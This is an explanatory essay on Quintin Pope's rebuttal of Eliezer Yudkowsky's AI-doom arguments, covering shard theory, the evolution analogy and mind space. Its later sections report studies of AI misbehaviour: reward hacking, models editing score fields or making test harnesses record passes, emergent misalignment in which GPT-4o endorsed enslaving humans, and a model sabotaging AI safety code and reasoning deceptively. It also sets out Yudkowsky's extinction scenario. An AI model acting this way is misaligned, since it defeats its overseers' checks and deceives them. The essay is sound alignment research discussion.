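# Quintin Pope's Objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Bankless Interview on AI Doom

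## What did Yudkowsky claim, and how did Pope set out to answer him?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend, and researchers disagree widely about how hard it is. In February 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. A month later Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, replied with *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a long post on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly overestimates how difficult it is to avoid building a hostile AI.

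### The interview

Bankless hosts Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman had prepared an agenda that opened with ChatGPT. They abandoned it once they understood what Yudkowsky was telling them because, in Hoffman's words, "what was the point?" The *Full Transcript* of the episode opens with a warning that Adams recorded afterwards, in which he compares Yudkowsky's honesty to that of a doctor with a terminally ill patient.

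When Adams asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself, Yudkowsky answered "Zero". He hoped the technology would stall, since a system that works 80% of the time is no use for jobs that need 99.999% reliability. But he expected that some small part of the money going into the field would buy a real advance, and that a laboratory would eventually have an AI able to write its own successor. Progress would then accelerate until it produced a superintelligence, by which he meant a system that beats any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task.

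Yudkowsky believed that nobody knows how to control in detail what such a system ends up caring about. Developers can shape how an AI behaves in the situations they train it on, but he saw no reason to think it would end up with the goal they train for. His main evidence was human evolution. He argued that an AI with an unplanned goal need not hate people to harm them, because they are "made of atoms that it can use for something else".

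He then used a chess analogy to argue that everyone would die. We can predict that Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, will win, even though we can't predict its moves. Similarly, he argued, a superintelligence would not leave everyone alive, because some other arrangement of the same atoms would suit its goal better and it would not play badly enough to miss that. He described to the hosts one way this might happen: the AI emails instructions to laboratories that synthesise proteins, pays someone to mix the results, and builds microscopic machines that kill everybody in the same second. He added that something smarter than he is might think of a better plan.

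The remaining step in Yudkowsky's argument is that researchers won't get second chances at alignment. The founders of AI research set goals in the mid-1950s that took the field about seventy years and many wrong turns to reach. Yudkowsky thought researchers would solve alignment the same way if they had fifty years and unlimited retries. But he argued that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill the people who would have learned from it.

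Much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on his claim that developers cannot choose what a superintelligence cares about. If that is true, the rest follows fairly quickly. But an AI that cared about people would have a reason to leave their atoms alone, and the lack of retries would matter less too. Pope aims most of his post at this claim, and he does not argue that an indifferent superintelligence would spare anyone.

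### Pope and his post

Working with real AI systems made Pope less worried about AI than he had been. According to *The conscience of AI*, a February 2024 profile from Oregon State University, he studied physics and applied mathematics at the University of Rochester and turned to AI around 2019 because he was concerned that the default path would end badly. At Oregon State, he and his supervisor, Xiaoli Fern, examined how small a change to the wording of a film review could flip a language model's verdict from positive to negative.

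By 2023 Pope could describe himself as an "alignment insider". He cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own vocabulary, which outsiders don't bother to learn, so outsiders attack the conclusion in general terms without addressing the arguments for it. As an insider, Pope wanted to address those arguments directly, so he goes through the interview in order, quoting each passage he disputes and then objecting to it. This makes the post thorough but hard to evaluate, because it mixes a central dispute about evolution with disagreements about the game of Go and the temperament of scientists, and gives little indication of how much depends on each.

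Pope defends the methods already in use and does not offer a new one to solve the problems Yudkowsky raises. He lists eleven more adventurous ideas that researchers have tried, including networks that edit themselves and simulated evolution of network designs, and reports that most do not work very well. He expects that those that do work will combine with existing alignment techniques after some ordinary engineering. Yudkowsky told Bankless that he did not really think the GPT line of technology would end the world, though he allowed that it might. Most of Pope's evidence comes from that line, so it bears on Yudkowsky's fear only to the extent that developers build the dangerous system in a similar way.

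### How developers train a model

Following the argument requires some knowledge of how neural networks are trained. A neural network consists of a huge number of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out more or less random. The developers then give the network a task, which for a language model is usually to predict the next piece of a text, and a formula scores the result. A procedure called gradient descent computes a small change to each weight that would improve the score, applies those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned.

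A model that can only predict text will continue any kind of text, including kinds nobody wants, so developers add a shorter stage of reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and a numerical reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This second model only approximates what people want. Pope acknowledges that developers often do not know the exact shape of the reward they use.

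Training also covers only some of the situations a model will meet. Researchers call the change from training situations to new ones distribution shift, and much of the worry about alignment concerns what happens then. If developers reward an AI for behaving well where they can check its work, will it also behave well where they can't? Yudkowsky told Bankless that he expects "other weird things" to start happening outside the training distribution. Pope agrees that this question is among the most fundamental in the field, but thinks researchers should look for an answer in how individual people acquire values during their lives.

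### Shard theory

Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had set out an account of this in 2022, called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that were formed by past rewards and become active in particular contexts.

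*shard theory is it true for humans*, a later assessment of the idea, retells their example of a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby happens to get some juice into its mouth. The taste activates its reward circuitry, the inborn brain systems that determine which experiences a person finds rewarding. The brain then strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before, such as grabbing the pouch, so the baby is more likely to grab it the next time it is within reach. Once grabbing works reliably, moving around to find the pouch also tends to lead to juice, so that habit grows stronger. Later the baby learns to keep track of where the pouch might be when it is out of sight. By then it is planning around juice, at least when something reminds it of juice, and it seems fair to say that it values juice. Countless other rewards build other tendencies, and an adult's values are the whole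 collection.

The baby wants juice and never had to want reward. The reward changed which thoughts came more readily afterwards, and its effect depended on what the baby was thinking and doing when the reward arrived. Pope applies the same reasoning to AI and denies that a realistic agent simply tries to maximise the output of its reward function.

If a trained AI need not want reward, developers have less reason to fear that it will scheme to seize control of its own reward signal. But they also cannot infer its values from the reward they specified. Yudkowsky would agree with this second point, since he argues that optimising an AI for one thing produces a system that internally pursues another. Pope, however, thinks the relation between rewards and the resulting values is regular enough for developers to use it to guide training.

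In a June 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast on alignment research, Pope gave a further reason for studying people. Nobody has a complete description of human values, and an AI that lacked some part nobody had thought to write down could go badly wrong. Pope compared the problem to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible surface better than any human copyist. A second painter will get the image slightly wrong but will also reproduce, at least in part, things the photographer never thought to record, such as the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. So the safest way to copy something one does not fully understand is to repeat the process that made it. He concluded that an AI should, as far as possible, form its values the way people form theirs.

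Filan replied that a camera is much easier to get than the skill of painting, and that engineering an AI directly towards a stated goal might likewise give finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope thought the analogy failed because deep learning corresponds to the painter and nothing corresponds to the camera, since no other approach to building general AI gets systems to do much of anything. He also argued that human learning already closely resembles deep learning. In his account, the brain puts most of its effort into predicting its next sensory inputs, with a little reinforcement learning to direct the result, and developers train language models in roughly the same way.

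The case for optimism relies heavily on this resemblance. Pope thinks the genome does not set people's values directly, but he grants that it influences them through the reward circuitry. If human decency depends a great deal on some detail of that circuitry that no developer knows how to reproduce, a similar learning process could still produce quite different values.

### The exchange in the comments

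In the interview, Yudkowsky said that people who knew the arguments and still disagreed with him lacked "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a clever opponent will find any flaw in a design. He also described optimists as bright-eyed youngsters waiting for reality to hit them over the head. Pope called it "pretty patronizing" to imply that he was optimistic only because he was inexperienced, but conceded that this did not make Yudkowsky wrong.

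Yudkowsky's first comment under the post began "This is kinda long." He asked which part was the strongest, so that if he had time to deal with only one, he could treat it as a sample of whether the post would hold up. He also shared another commenter's puzzlement about why Pope had answered an obviously simplified podcast and not the more detailed arguments elsewhere. One reader found this "enraging", given how often people in Yudkowsky's circle complain that critics ignore their ideas. Others thought the request reasonable because he had already debated several well-informed critics at length. Yudkowsky then repeated his point about the podcast and wrote that anyone who wanted to grapple with his ideas should pick an item from "A List of Lethalities", his 2022 essay giving numbered reasons to expect disaster.

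Pope answered that he had already done so. Seven months earlier he had published a post on item 16 of that list, the claim that training an AI hard on an exact target does not make it keep pursuing that target in new conditions. He noted that the earlier post had received less than 5% as many comments as the new one had in a day.

When asked for his strongest point, Pope named his passage on whether current AI improves itself, where he told Yudkowsky he was "pretty sure you're just wrong". But he said he would be most interested in a response to the passages on evolution. Yudkowsky responded only to the passage on self-improvement, not to those on evolution. He wrote that Pope had "straightforwardly completely misunderstood" him, because he had been talking about inference (running a finished model), not training. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him and thanked Yudkowsky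 for the clarification. He added the correction to his post, along with his reasons for thinking the corrected claim was also wrong.

The passage Pope was surest of rested on a misreading, and that counts against him. But it was a poor sample of the whole post, and Pope is partly to blame for that because he offered the objection he felt most certain about ahead of the one he most wanted answered.

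### Was the interview a fair target?

Yudkowsky had a point about unscripted speech. Besides the misunderstanding over self-improvement, there was confusion over his remark that he must be wrong about something, which he compared to building a first rocket. Pope could not tell whether Yudkowsky meant himself or the optimists. Pope had no real objection to one reading but thought the other was "an extremely serious mistake". A written essay would probably have made the meaning clear, and Pope's reply might have been several paragraphs shorter.

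Some readers in the thread replied that Yudkowsky had chosen to make these arguments to a large lay audience, which had no way of knowing that a more careful version existed. The interview never mentions "A List of Lethalities". On this view, Pope was writing for the podcast's listeners and owed them an answer to what they had heard. It was also unclear which text a critic should address. As late as November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), replying to critics of their own work on AI, complained that the AI safety community had "no standard argument to respond to". They thought the nearest thing to one was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had published that year.

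Pope's choice to respond to the interview matters more for some objections than for others. Yudkowsky makes the argument from evolution both in the interview and in item 16 of his list, so relying on the podcast does little to weaken Pope's objection to it. Pope's objection about self-improvement depended on the exact meaning of a spoken phrase, so relying on the podcast weakened it somewhat.

### After 2023

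Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have written a direct reply to Pope since that exchange. MIRI's *The Problem*, published a month before the book, restates the institute's case without responding to him.

If anything, Pope became more optimistic. In September 2023 he won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which earlier alignment methods stop working. Oregon State University reported that by February 2024 he put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1%. That may not measure the same thing as his 5% estimate of a year before, since "pure" seems to exclude disasters that people cause with AI's help. By then he was worried about disasters of that kind: control of AI in too few hands, more effective censorship, and a "values lock-in" that would halt social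 progress.

In December 2026, the newest post on Pope's LessWrong profile was an essay from the AI Optimists blog that disputes the idea that future AIs will scheme against their makers. He seems to have made no later public statement of his overall view. Both of his estimates therefore predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and it is unknown whether he still stands by them.

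## Does human evolution show that training will instil the wrong values?

The Bankless hosts asked Yudkowsky why it should be so hard to give an AI even basic morality. He pointed to natural selection, the only process known to have produced a general intelligence. Selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, including through relatives. Yet nobody had a concept of it until scientists worked it out, and very few people have made it their goal since.

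Yudkowsky gives two examples in the *Full Transcript*. Our ancestors' sex drive led to children, but people now have sex with condoms. If selection had been an engineer with foresight, he says, the thought of condoms would revolt us and men would be fighting for the right to donate to sperm banks. The other example is ice cream. Our ancestors needed calories and salt, so they evolved a taste for honey and cooked gazelle. Ice cream, which was invented much later, suits that taste better than any food that was available while it evolved.

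Yudkowsky's modest conclusion is that no law of physics or mathematics guarantees that optimising hard for a simple goal will produce a mind that wants that goal. He also argues, more boldly, that gradient descent may well do worse than evolution did. Natural selection had to fit everything into a small genome, which favours simple solutions, whereas gradient descent could leave an AI wanting thousands or millions of little things that its makers never intended.

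A single counterexample is enough to show that training can instil the wrong values, but not how often or how badly it goes wrong. To judge that, we need to know how closely evolution resembles AI training. Pope thinks the resemblance is so weak that we can learn "roughly nothing" from evolution about how difficult alignment is.

### Pope's three levels

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope divides every existing learning system into three levels:

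| What the level does | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has picked up | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Momentary brain activity | Activations, the temporary numbers the network computes for each input |

Evolution changes the genome but has almost no direct effect on the connections between brain cells, where Pope thinks a person's values mostly reside. A woman who has learned to hunt, or to care about strangers, does not pass those brain connections on to her daughter, who has to learn the same things again. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes an AI's weights, which hold whatever skills and values the AI has acquired.

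Pope grants that the genome wires a few circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat. But he thinks evolution can influence people's values only through the reward circuitry, which gives it very poor control. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of the fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

He adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could never have favoured reward circuitry that made people value it. An AI trained on human writing will presumably have a concept of human values during training. This difference seems more important than the one about levels, since a mind can hardly come to value something it cannot represent. But having the concept only makes it possible for training to make the AI care about human values, and whether training will do so is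 still disputed.

Pope's table matches evolution with the developer who chooses the training code, and gradient descent with what happens in a person's brain over a lifetime. One commenter on the post instead compared the long training of a language model to our evolutionary history, and the model's reading of a single prompt to a lifetime. Pope had listed ways in which evolution was a worse designer than we are: it was stupider, had cruder tools, and relied on tiny tweaks repeated over millions of generations. The commenter thought most of this described gradient descent fairly well.

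Neither mapping is exact. Pope's captures where learning is stored, which matters when asking how stored values carry over to new situations. But the commenter was right that developers also rely on a blind process that makes small changes, and that they mostly train for something easy to measure, such as predicting text, when they want something else.

### Ice cream, step by step

Pope complains that people treat the ice cream story as an allegory when they could trace its causes. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection favoured reward circuitry that responds to those foods. When a person today eats ice cream, that circuitry fires and makes them more inclined to seek out ice cream. Companies notice that they can make money from foods with this effect, and they make more of them.

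No trained person in this story behaves unexpectedly. The person does something, gets a reward for it, and then does it more. The same account applies to condom use, since a condom prevents pregnancy but leaves the reward largely in place.

This is why Pope denies that our taste for ice cream is a case of misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves as intended in training but pursues something else in new situations. Misgeneralisation would require training a system in one setting and then observing the same system in another. The ancestral hunter and the modern ice cream eater are two systems with similar genomes, but each learned from scratch in a different world. Two systems with different training will usually differ more than one system does across two settings, so treating our evolutionary past as our "training" makes people too pessimistic about how stable an AI's behaviour is.

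Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that this changes the subject. They claimed that people came out misaligned with what selection favoured, not that a person's own learning had failed. Pope's causal chain explains that misalignment but doesn't disprove it. One commenter said the values that need aligning are in the reward circuitry itself, and that circuitry did end up rewarding things that do nothing for fitness.

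The two sides are making different predictions. A liking for ice cream is easy to predict if you know which of a person's actions brought a reward, but much harder if you know only that selection favoured fitness. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum showed how hard by pointing out that Yudkowsky had his facts wrong. Ice cream is roughly 20% sugar and 10% fat, while an equal mixture of honey and animal fat, which our ancestors could have made, is about 41% sugar and 50% fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought it made the analogy more meaningful, because people's liking for ice cream depends on details such as its being frozen, which nobody would have guessed from the ancestral diet.

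Yudkowsky later suggested that an alien studying our evolution would expect us to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes. Someone tested this by serving the dish at a writing retreat. Of the ten or so people who tasted it, six filled in a survey. Two preferred it to ice cream, one rated the two equally, and none gave it less than 7 out of 10. This suggests that the alien's prediction would have been more accurate than Yudkowsky implies, but six volunteers at a writing retreat are weak evidence.

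Pope's kind of prediction is more useful for AI because developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training data and the rewards.

### Doing something without wanting it

Pope agrees with Yudkowsky that training a system to do something need not make it want that thing, and adds that it almost never does. A GPT model predicts text extremely well, but Pope doubts that it wants to. He compares it to water, which flows downhill but doesn't dig out a lakebed to get lower. People's brains are also very good at predicting what their eyes will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make those predictions easier.

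Pope later admitted that the comparison with people "overclaims a bit". Some of the brain's rewards may track something like predictability. One commenter remembered being bothered by all the conversations around him in a history class and wishing that less was going on. Pope still thinks few people care much about visual prediction for its own sake.

Yudkowsky offered the hosts a "very unreliable wild guess" that a system trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny pseudo-humans that are easier to predict. Pope concludes instead that a model with no desire to predict has no reason to fill the world with predictable things. He reports that when a prompt tells a model it can influence its future training data, it picks texts that suit the role the prompt has given it rather than the most predictable ones. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's guess, since the behavior of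 a model playing a role may not reveal much about what a more capable agent would want.

### "Don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions"

Pope's lesson from the ice cream case is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He says this isn't easy, but he thinks developers can work on it with existing methods.

One baffled commenter asked whether Pope was proposing that developers use the true reward function to avoid misalignment. The commenter objected that if they could write down a reward that was always correct, much of the problem would already be gone. Pope replied that he wasn't proposing anything. He was arguing that the ice cream example doesn't illustrate a failure that matters for alignment, because a person's reward explains their taste for ice cream. An AI might still behave badly for other reasons.

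The critic then accepted that an agent doing what it was rewarded for is not an example of training producing the wrong inner goal. But he still expected developers to reward the wrong things, because they would choose a simple reward over a correct one. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes one of many examples, an agent trained in 2016 on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored on average 20% more than human players by going round in circles to hit the same few targets, and it never finished the race.

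Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that even a reward that only rarely departs from what the designers want can lead to very bad behaviour. Developers usually guard against this by penalising the model for straying too far from a trusted version of itself, but Cohen and colleagues question how far developers can rely on this safeguard.

A different objection applies even if developers never reward a bad action. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training example and to different behaviour only in situations the AI has not yet met, developers cannot use rewards on those examples to teach the AI one goal rather than the other. Pope correctly replied that ice cream is no example of this, since the person had already eaten it and been rewarded, but his reply doesn't address the general objection. Another commenter pointed out that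 an AI can behave perfectly in training and still discover a harmful option later, in a world that looks quite different.

*Reward Function Design*, an essay on reinforcement learning, gives a more troubling example than dessert. It predicts that an AI penalised for lying will learn to avoid getting caught. Developers can penalise only the lies they catch, so a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying.

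Pope's side can respond that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so the training data constrains what they learn more than it appears to. But what is simple for a network may look strange to us, and several simple goals could fit the same data. It isn't obvious that "never lie" is simpler than "never get caught", especially if the developers sometimes reward a lie by mistake.

### The book, and the case of selective breeding

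Yudkowsky and Soares kept the evolution argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", adds the example of sucralose, which tastes like sugar but lacks the energy that led humans to evolve a taste for sugar. One reviewer, who liked the book better than some of Yudkowsky's earlier work, thought the analogy was fine as an aid to intuition. But he thought it couldn't be decisive unless the book addressed the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning, and he found that it mostly didn't.

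Barnett and colleagues were harsher in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Given the book's title, they had expected it to be full of evidence, and they complained that it offered parables and analogies instead. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and were answering its critics, so they are hardly neutral. But their complaint is fair when applied to this chapter's use of evolution. Pope had published detailed objections two years earlier, and the chapter's account of how people came to like sweeteners does not answer them.

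Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, had suggested in 2022 that animal breeding makes a better analogy. He thought that breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely produce people with both traits, at least across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities". Yudkowsky called Christiano's essay as a whole a solid contribution. But after the book came out, one critic still could not find MIRI's answer to the breeding argument.

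The breeding example is awkward for Yudkowsky, because a breeder also optimises from the outside and gets a creature that knows nothing of the breeder's aims. It is slightly awkward for Pope too, because breeders work only on the genome, as evolution does. If they succeed, acting on the genome cannot be what ruins the outcome. Unlike evolution, breeders have a particular character in mind, can look at each generation, and can change course. Pope says the same of AI developers, and this is probably a better argument than his table.

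Breeding also has limits, because a breeder selects on the behaviour he sees and can end up selecting an animal that behaves well only while he is watching. Dogs are not clever enough to exploit this systematically, but Yudkowsky is worried about a system that would be. Christiano's estimate also allows for an eventual breakdown, so the breeding case mostly supports optimism about AIs that people can still supervise.

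### Experiments on single systems

Pope asked for evidence about one system, trained in one setting and then observed in another, and researchers had already produced some. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents could still jump over obstacles well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

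This is the problem the commenters raised, in which two goals fit the same data. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in training, and the agents had learned something closer to "go right", which is arguably the simpler goal. The result supports Yudkowsky's case because it shows that Pope's lesson is not enough even when developers follow it exactly and never reward a bad action. But the researchers also found that putting the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. That supports Pope's case, since he expects better data to fix such problems, provided that somebody has thought of the situation in advance.

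Language models generalise in odder ways. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

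Pope can say that the developers trained the model to do something bad and got a bad model. Yudkowsky can say that they trained it to have one narrow fault and got hostility to humanity, which few people would have predicted. Both are right, but the control with the security class supports Pope more. The code was identical, and the result depended on whether writing it amounted to deceiving someone. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of character it was, and humans can at least understand that kind of generalisation.

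Anthropic's November 2025 study is closer to the dispute because it used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, such as making a program exit so that the test software records a pass. They then trained it on tasks where these tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests outside its training. When the researchers asked it to work on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses involved deceptive private reasoning.

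Ordinary RLHF then made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it stayed misaligned on longer tasks where it acted as an agent. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the commentator TheZvi argued that teaching good behaviour in one set of situations can fix the model's behaviour there but not elsewhere, which makes it "a terrible long term strategy". This part of the result supports Yudkowsky, because a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem solved.

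The remedies that worked support Pope. Penalising the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, as his lesson would suggest. More surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated as much as before. Its actions and rewards were much the same, but it turned out quite differently because cheating no longer meant breaking the rules. Shard theory holds that a reward's effect depends on what the learner is thinking when the reward arrives, and this result is unusually direct evidence for that.

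Anthropic's researchers knew which tricks to look for because they had supplied the documents describing them. In ordinary training, developers have to notice the cheating first. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained in four scenarios, each with a built-in weakness. In one, the model had to submit its code in a file that also contained a field for the score, and models learned to change the score instead of doing the task. The paper reports that in all four scenarios, models learned to exploit the flaw as they improved during standard reinforcement learning. Pope's advice is therefore harder to follow with a better model, because the model will find more of the bad actions that its developers are accidentally rewarding.

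## How precisely must an AI's values be set for it to be safe?

Training may never give an AI exactly the values its developers intended, so it matters how large an error people could tolerate. Yudkowsky's answer starts with mind space, the set of all possible minds. In the *Full Transcript*, he asks the Bankless hosts to imagine it as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. He describes people as "the same make and model of car", painted slightly different colours. He says the sphere also contains minds kinder than any human, including some considerate enough to leave people alone now and then, but that nobody knows how to "pluck out" one of those.

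Pope calls this picture "extremely misleading" in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Things that could vary in a huge number of ways usually vary in far fewer. If you set every pixel of an image at random, you will almost always get static, because real photographs occupy a tiny, oddly shaped part of the space of possible images. Pope thinks the minds that can be built likewise occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and he compares them to a sparse hairball with vast gaps between the strands.

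Pope estimates the size of the hairball, the region of likely future minds, by multiplying the number of learning methods that work, the number of data sets that could train a powerful AI, and the variation between training runs. He expects all three to be small. He says researchers who only wanted a system that was good at language ended up with a method much like the brain's, and most of their data is human text from the web. He suggests that humans are spread widely through the region, because people's lives differ more than AI training sets do.

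The point about data was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where a program can check the answer and no human needs to demonstrate it. The cheating models in Anthropic's study developed their bad behavior during that kind of training.

### Does the size of mind space matter?

Yudkowsky had been making arguments about the size of mind space since at least 2008, when he wrote that any claim about all the minds that a trillion bits can specify has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified". Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a useful protein because hardly any of the possible proteins do anything useful. But evolution doesn't pick proteins at random. Working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins (those for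 seeing red and green are about 96% similar), so evolution can get from one to another in small steps.

AI developers also start from human data and earlier models. Gyges argues that this makes the size of the whole space irrelevant, but that MIRI's case has always rested on it. When critics object, he says, Yudkowsky's defenders retreat to the much weaker claim that a dangerous AI is possible.

Gyges is right about the size of the space of possible minds, but this weakens the interview's argument less than that of the older essays. Yudkowsky told the hosts that good minds exist somewhere in that space, then used evolution to argue that our tools are too imprecise to reach them. This argument is about steering, so it would apply even if the space were small. Gyges also allows that things could go very wrong if researchers badly misjudge how big a step they have taken or how well they understand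 their existing systems, and Yudkowsky thinks they are doing so.

### Pope's two experiments

Pope cites two papers to show that training runs can produce only a narrow range of minds. The first, *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, joins parts of separately trained networks. Two networks can store the same information in different coordinates, like two maps of a city with different grids, so the paper describes each input by its similarity, within the network, to a fixed set of reference inputs. The later part of one network can then use the output of the earlier part of another without retraining. This is good evidence that similar networks, given similar data, organise it in similar ways.

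In the second paper, *Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True*, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. Pope says the technique would produce a range of possible "minds" with at most 40 dimensions.

But the researchers found those 40 directions only by first training the network in the ordinary way, saving its weights at intervals, and calculating the directions that best captured how the weights had moved. Then they trained again, allowing movement only along those directions. A run from a different random start would have given its own 40 directions. The result shows that one run follows a surprisingly simple path, but it shows very little about how close two separate runs end up.

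Pope acknowledges that ordinary training is much less restricted than this. Even a low number of dimensions would not guarantee safe values, because a single dimension could have a kind mind at one end and a cruel one at the other.

### Do separately trained models converge?

Better evidence for Pope's view came after his post. Language models represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers called an embedding. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for translating one model's embeddings into another's without any matched pairs of examples. This should be possible only if the two models arrange meanings in roughly the same shape.

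Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) are more sceptical in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that some popular measures of similarity go up just because networks get bigger. Once they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items still tended to have the same close neighbours across models, so some convergence seems real, but less than people had thought.

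*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, is more awkward for Pope because it concerns preferences. The researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, but only when both had started from the same base model. The preference apparently passed through details of the weights that separately trained models don't share. Two models could have closely matching concepts of an owl and still differ in whatever produces a preference for owls.

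### Bensinger's reply

A month after Pope's post, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, made the pessimists' case without the sphere. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) considers plans instead of minds. Suppose you picked a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, and you knew only that it would succeed at something far beyond present human ability, such as running a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans for very hard goals work better if they include gathering resources and removing threats, and people are both a resource and a threat.

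Human plans are rarely like this, because human brains share a lot of machinery that AIs lack. Bensinger argues that current methods will produce planners closer to the random kind than to a civilisation of human geniuses, though he admits that neither description is a good one. Training on human text doesn't reassure him, because he thinks a system can predict people well without being like them, just as it can predict clouds without resembling one.

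Pope replied that you can describe any process that produces plans, including a human brain, as random sampling with some set of biases. He said anyone making the argument needs to specify what an AI's biases are and how they differ from ours. A commenter called dxu asked why it wasn't enough that they do differ, and why a mind with arbitrary other biases would come up with the kind of plans we do. Pope answered that people's biases differ too, yet we are not all hopelessly at odds. He gave the example of patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, who don't have alien values even though their brains have a significantly different structure.

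In the comment dxu was answering, Pope also considered writing a full post on whether brains and artificial networks converge. He expected to find a small or moderate advantage for convergence, and added that "the implications for alignment are murky anyways". This is much more cautious than his original post, and it seems about right given the evidence since then.

The most enthusiastic supporter of convergence in the comments on Bensinger's post eventually made a similar concession. He considered language models "extremely human", since they learn from human thought and, in his view, arrive at the same internal representations as the brain's language areas, but he agreed that this similarity isn't enough for alignment. His example was AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. He said that two such agents with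 exactly the same model of the world but different reward functions "may well end up killing each other".

The same thing happens in real models on a smaller scale. The version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code presumably kept nearly all of the original's knowledge, but it sometimes recommended enslaving humanity. The supporter still hoped that developers who control the data can influence an AI's values too, because human text contains plans and value judgements as well as facts. That hope is reasonable, but it now depends on how well training works rather than on the shape of mind space.

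One commenter under Pope's post doubted that human values would be good enough even if an AI copied them perfectly. People often treat weak outsiders badly, as with farmed animals and poorer countries, and all of us would be weak outsiders to a powerful AI. This objection applies even if Pope is right that future minds will lie near our own.

### Copying a strawberry

In his Bankless interview, Yudkowsky proposed a test that involves almost no morality. The AI must make a second strawberry that matches the first cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. He didn't say the hard part was teaching an AI the subtleties of morality.

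Yudkowsky chose the task because nobody can do it yet. The AI would have to invent very advanced biotechnology or primitive nanotechnology, so its makers couldn't keep it safe by limiting its intelligence. They want only one strawberry and no catastrophe, but he thinks no existing method could reliably achieve that.

Pope first objects that human values don't work this way. You can't raise a child to care about duplicating a strawberry and nothing else, so a method that could instil such a goal would have to be very different from the only process we know of that produces values compatible with ours. He sees no guarantee that such a method exists.

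He also rejects the assumption that a good alignment technique should work equally well for every goal. Deep learning most easily instils behaviour that appears often in the training data. That data contains almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but many examples of people following instructions, doing research and supervising AIs. Pope would train an AI on broad aims like these, along with "avoid disrupting stuff", and then have it work towards duplicating a strawberry through many steps of research under human supervision. He wouldn't want a technique that worked for every goal, because somebody could use it to make an AI obsessed with paperclips.

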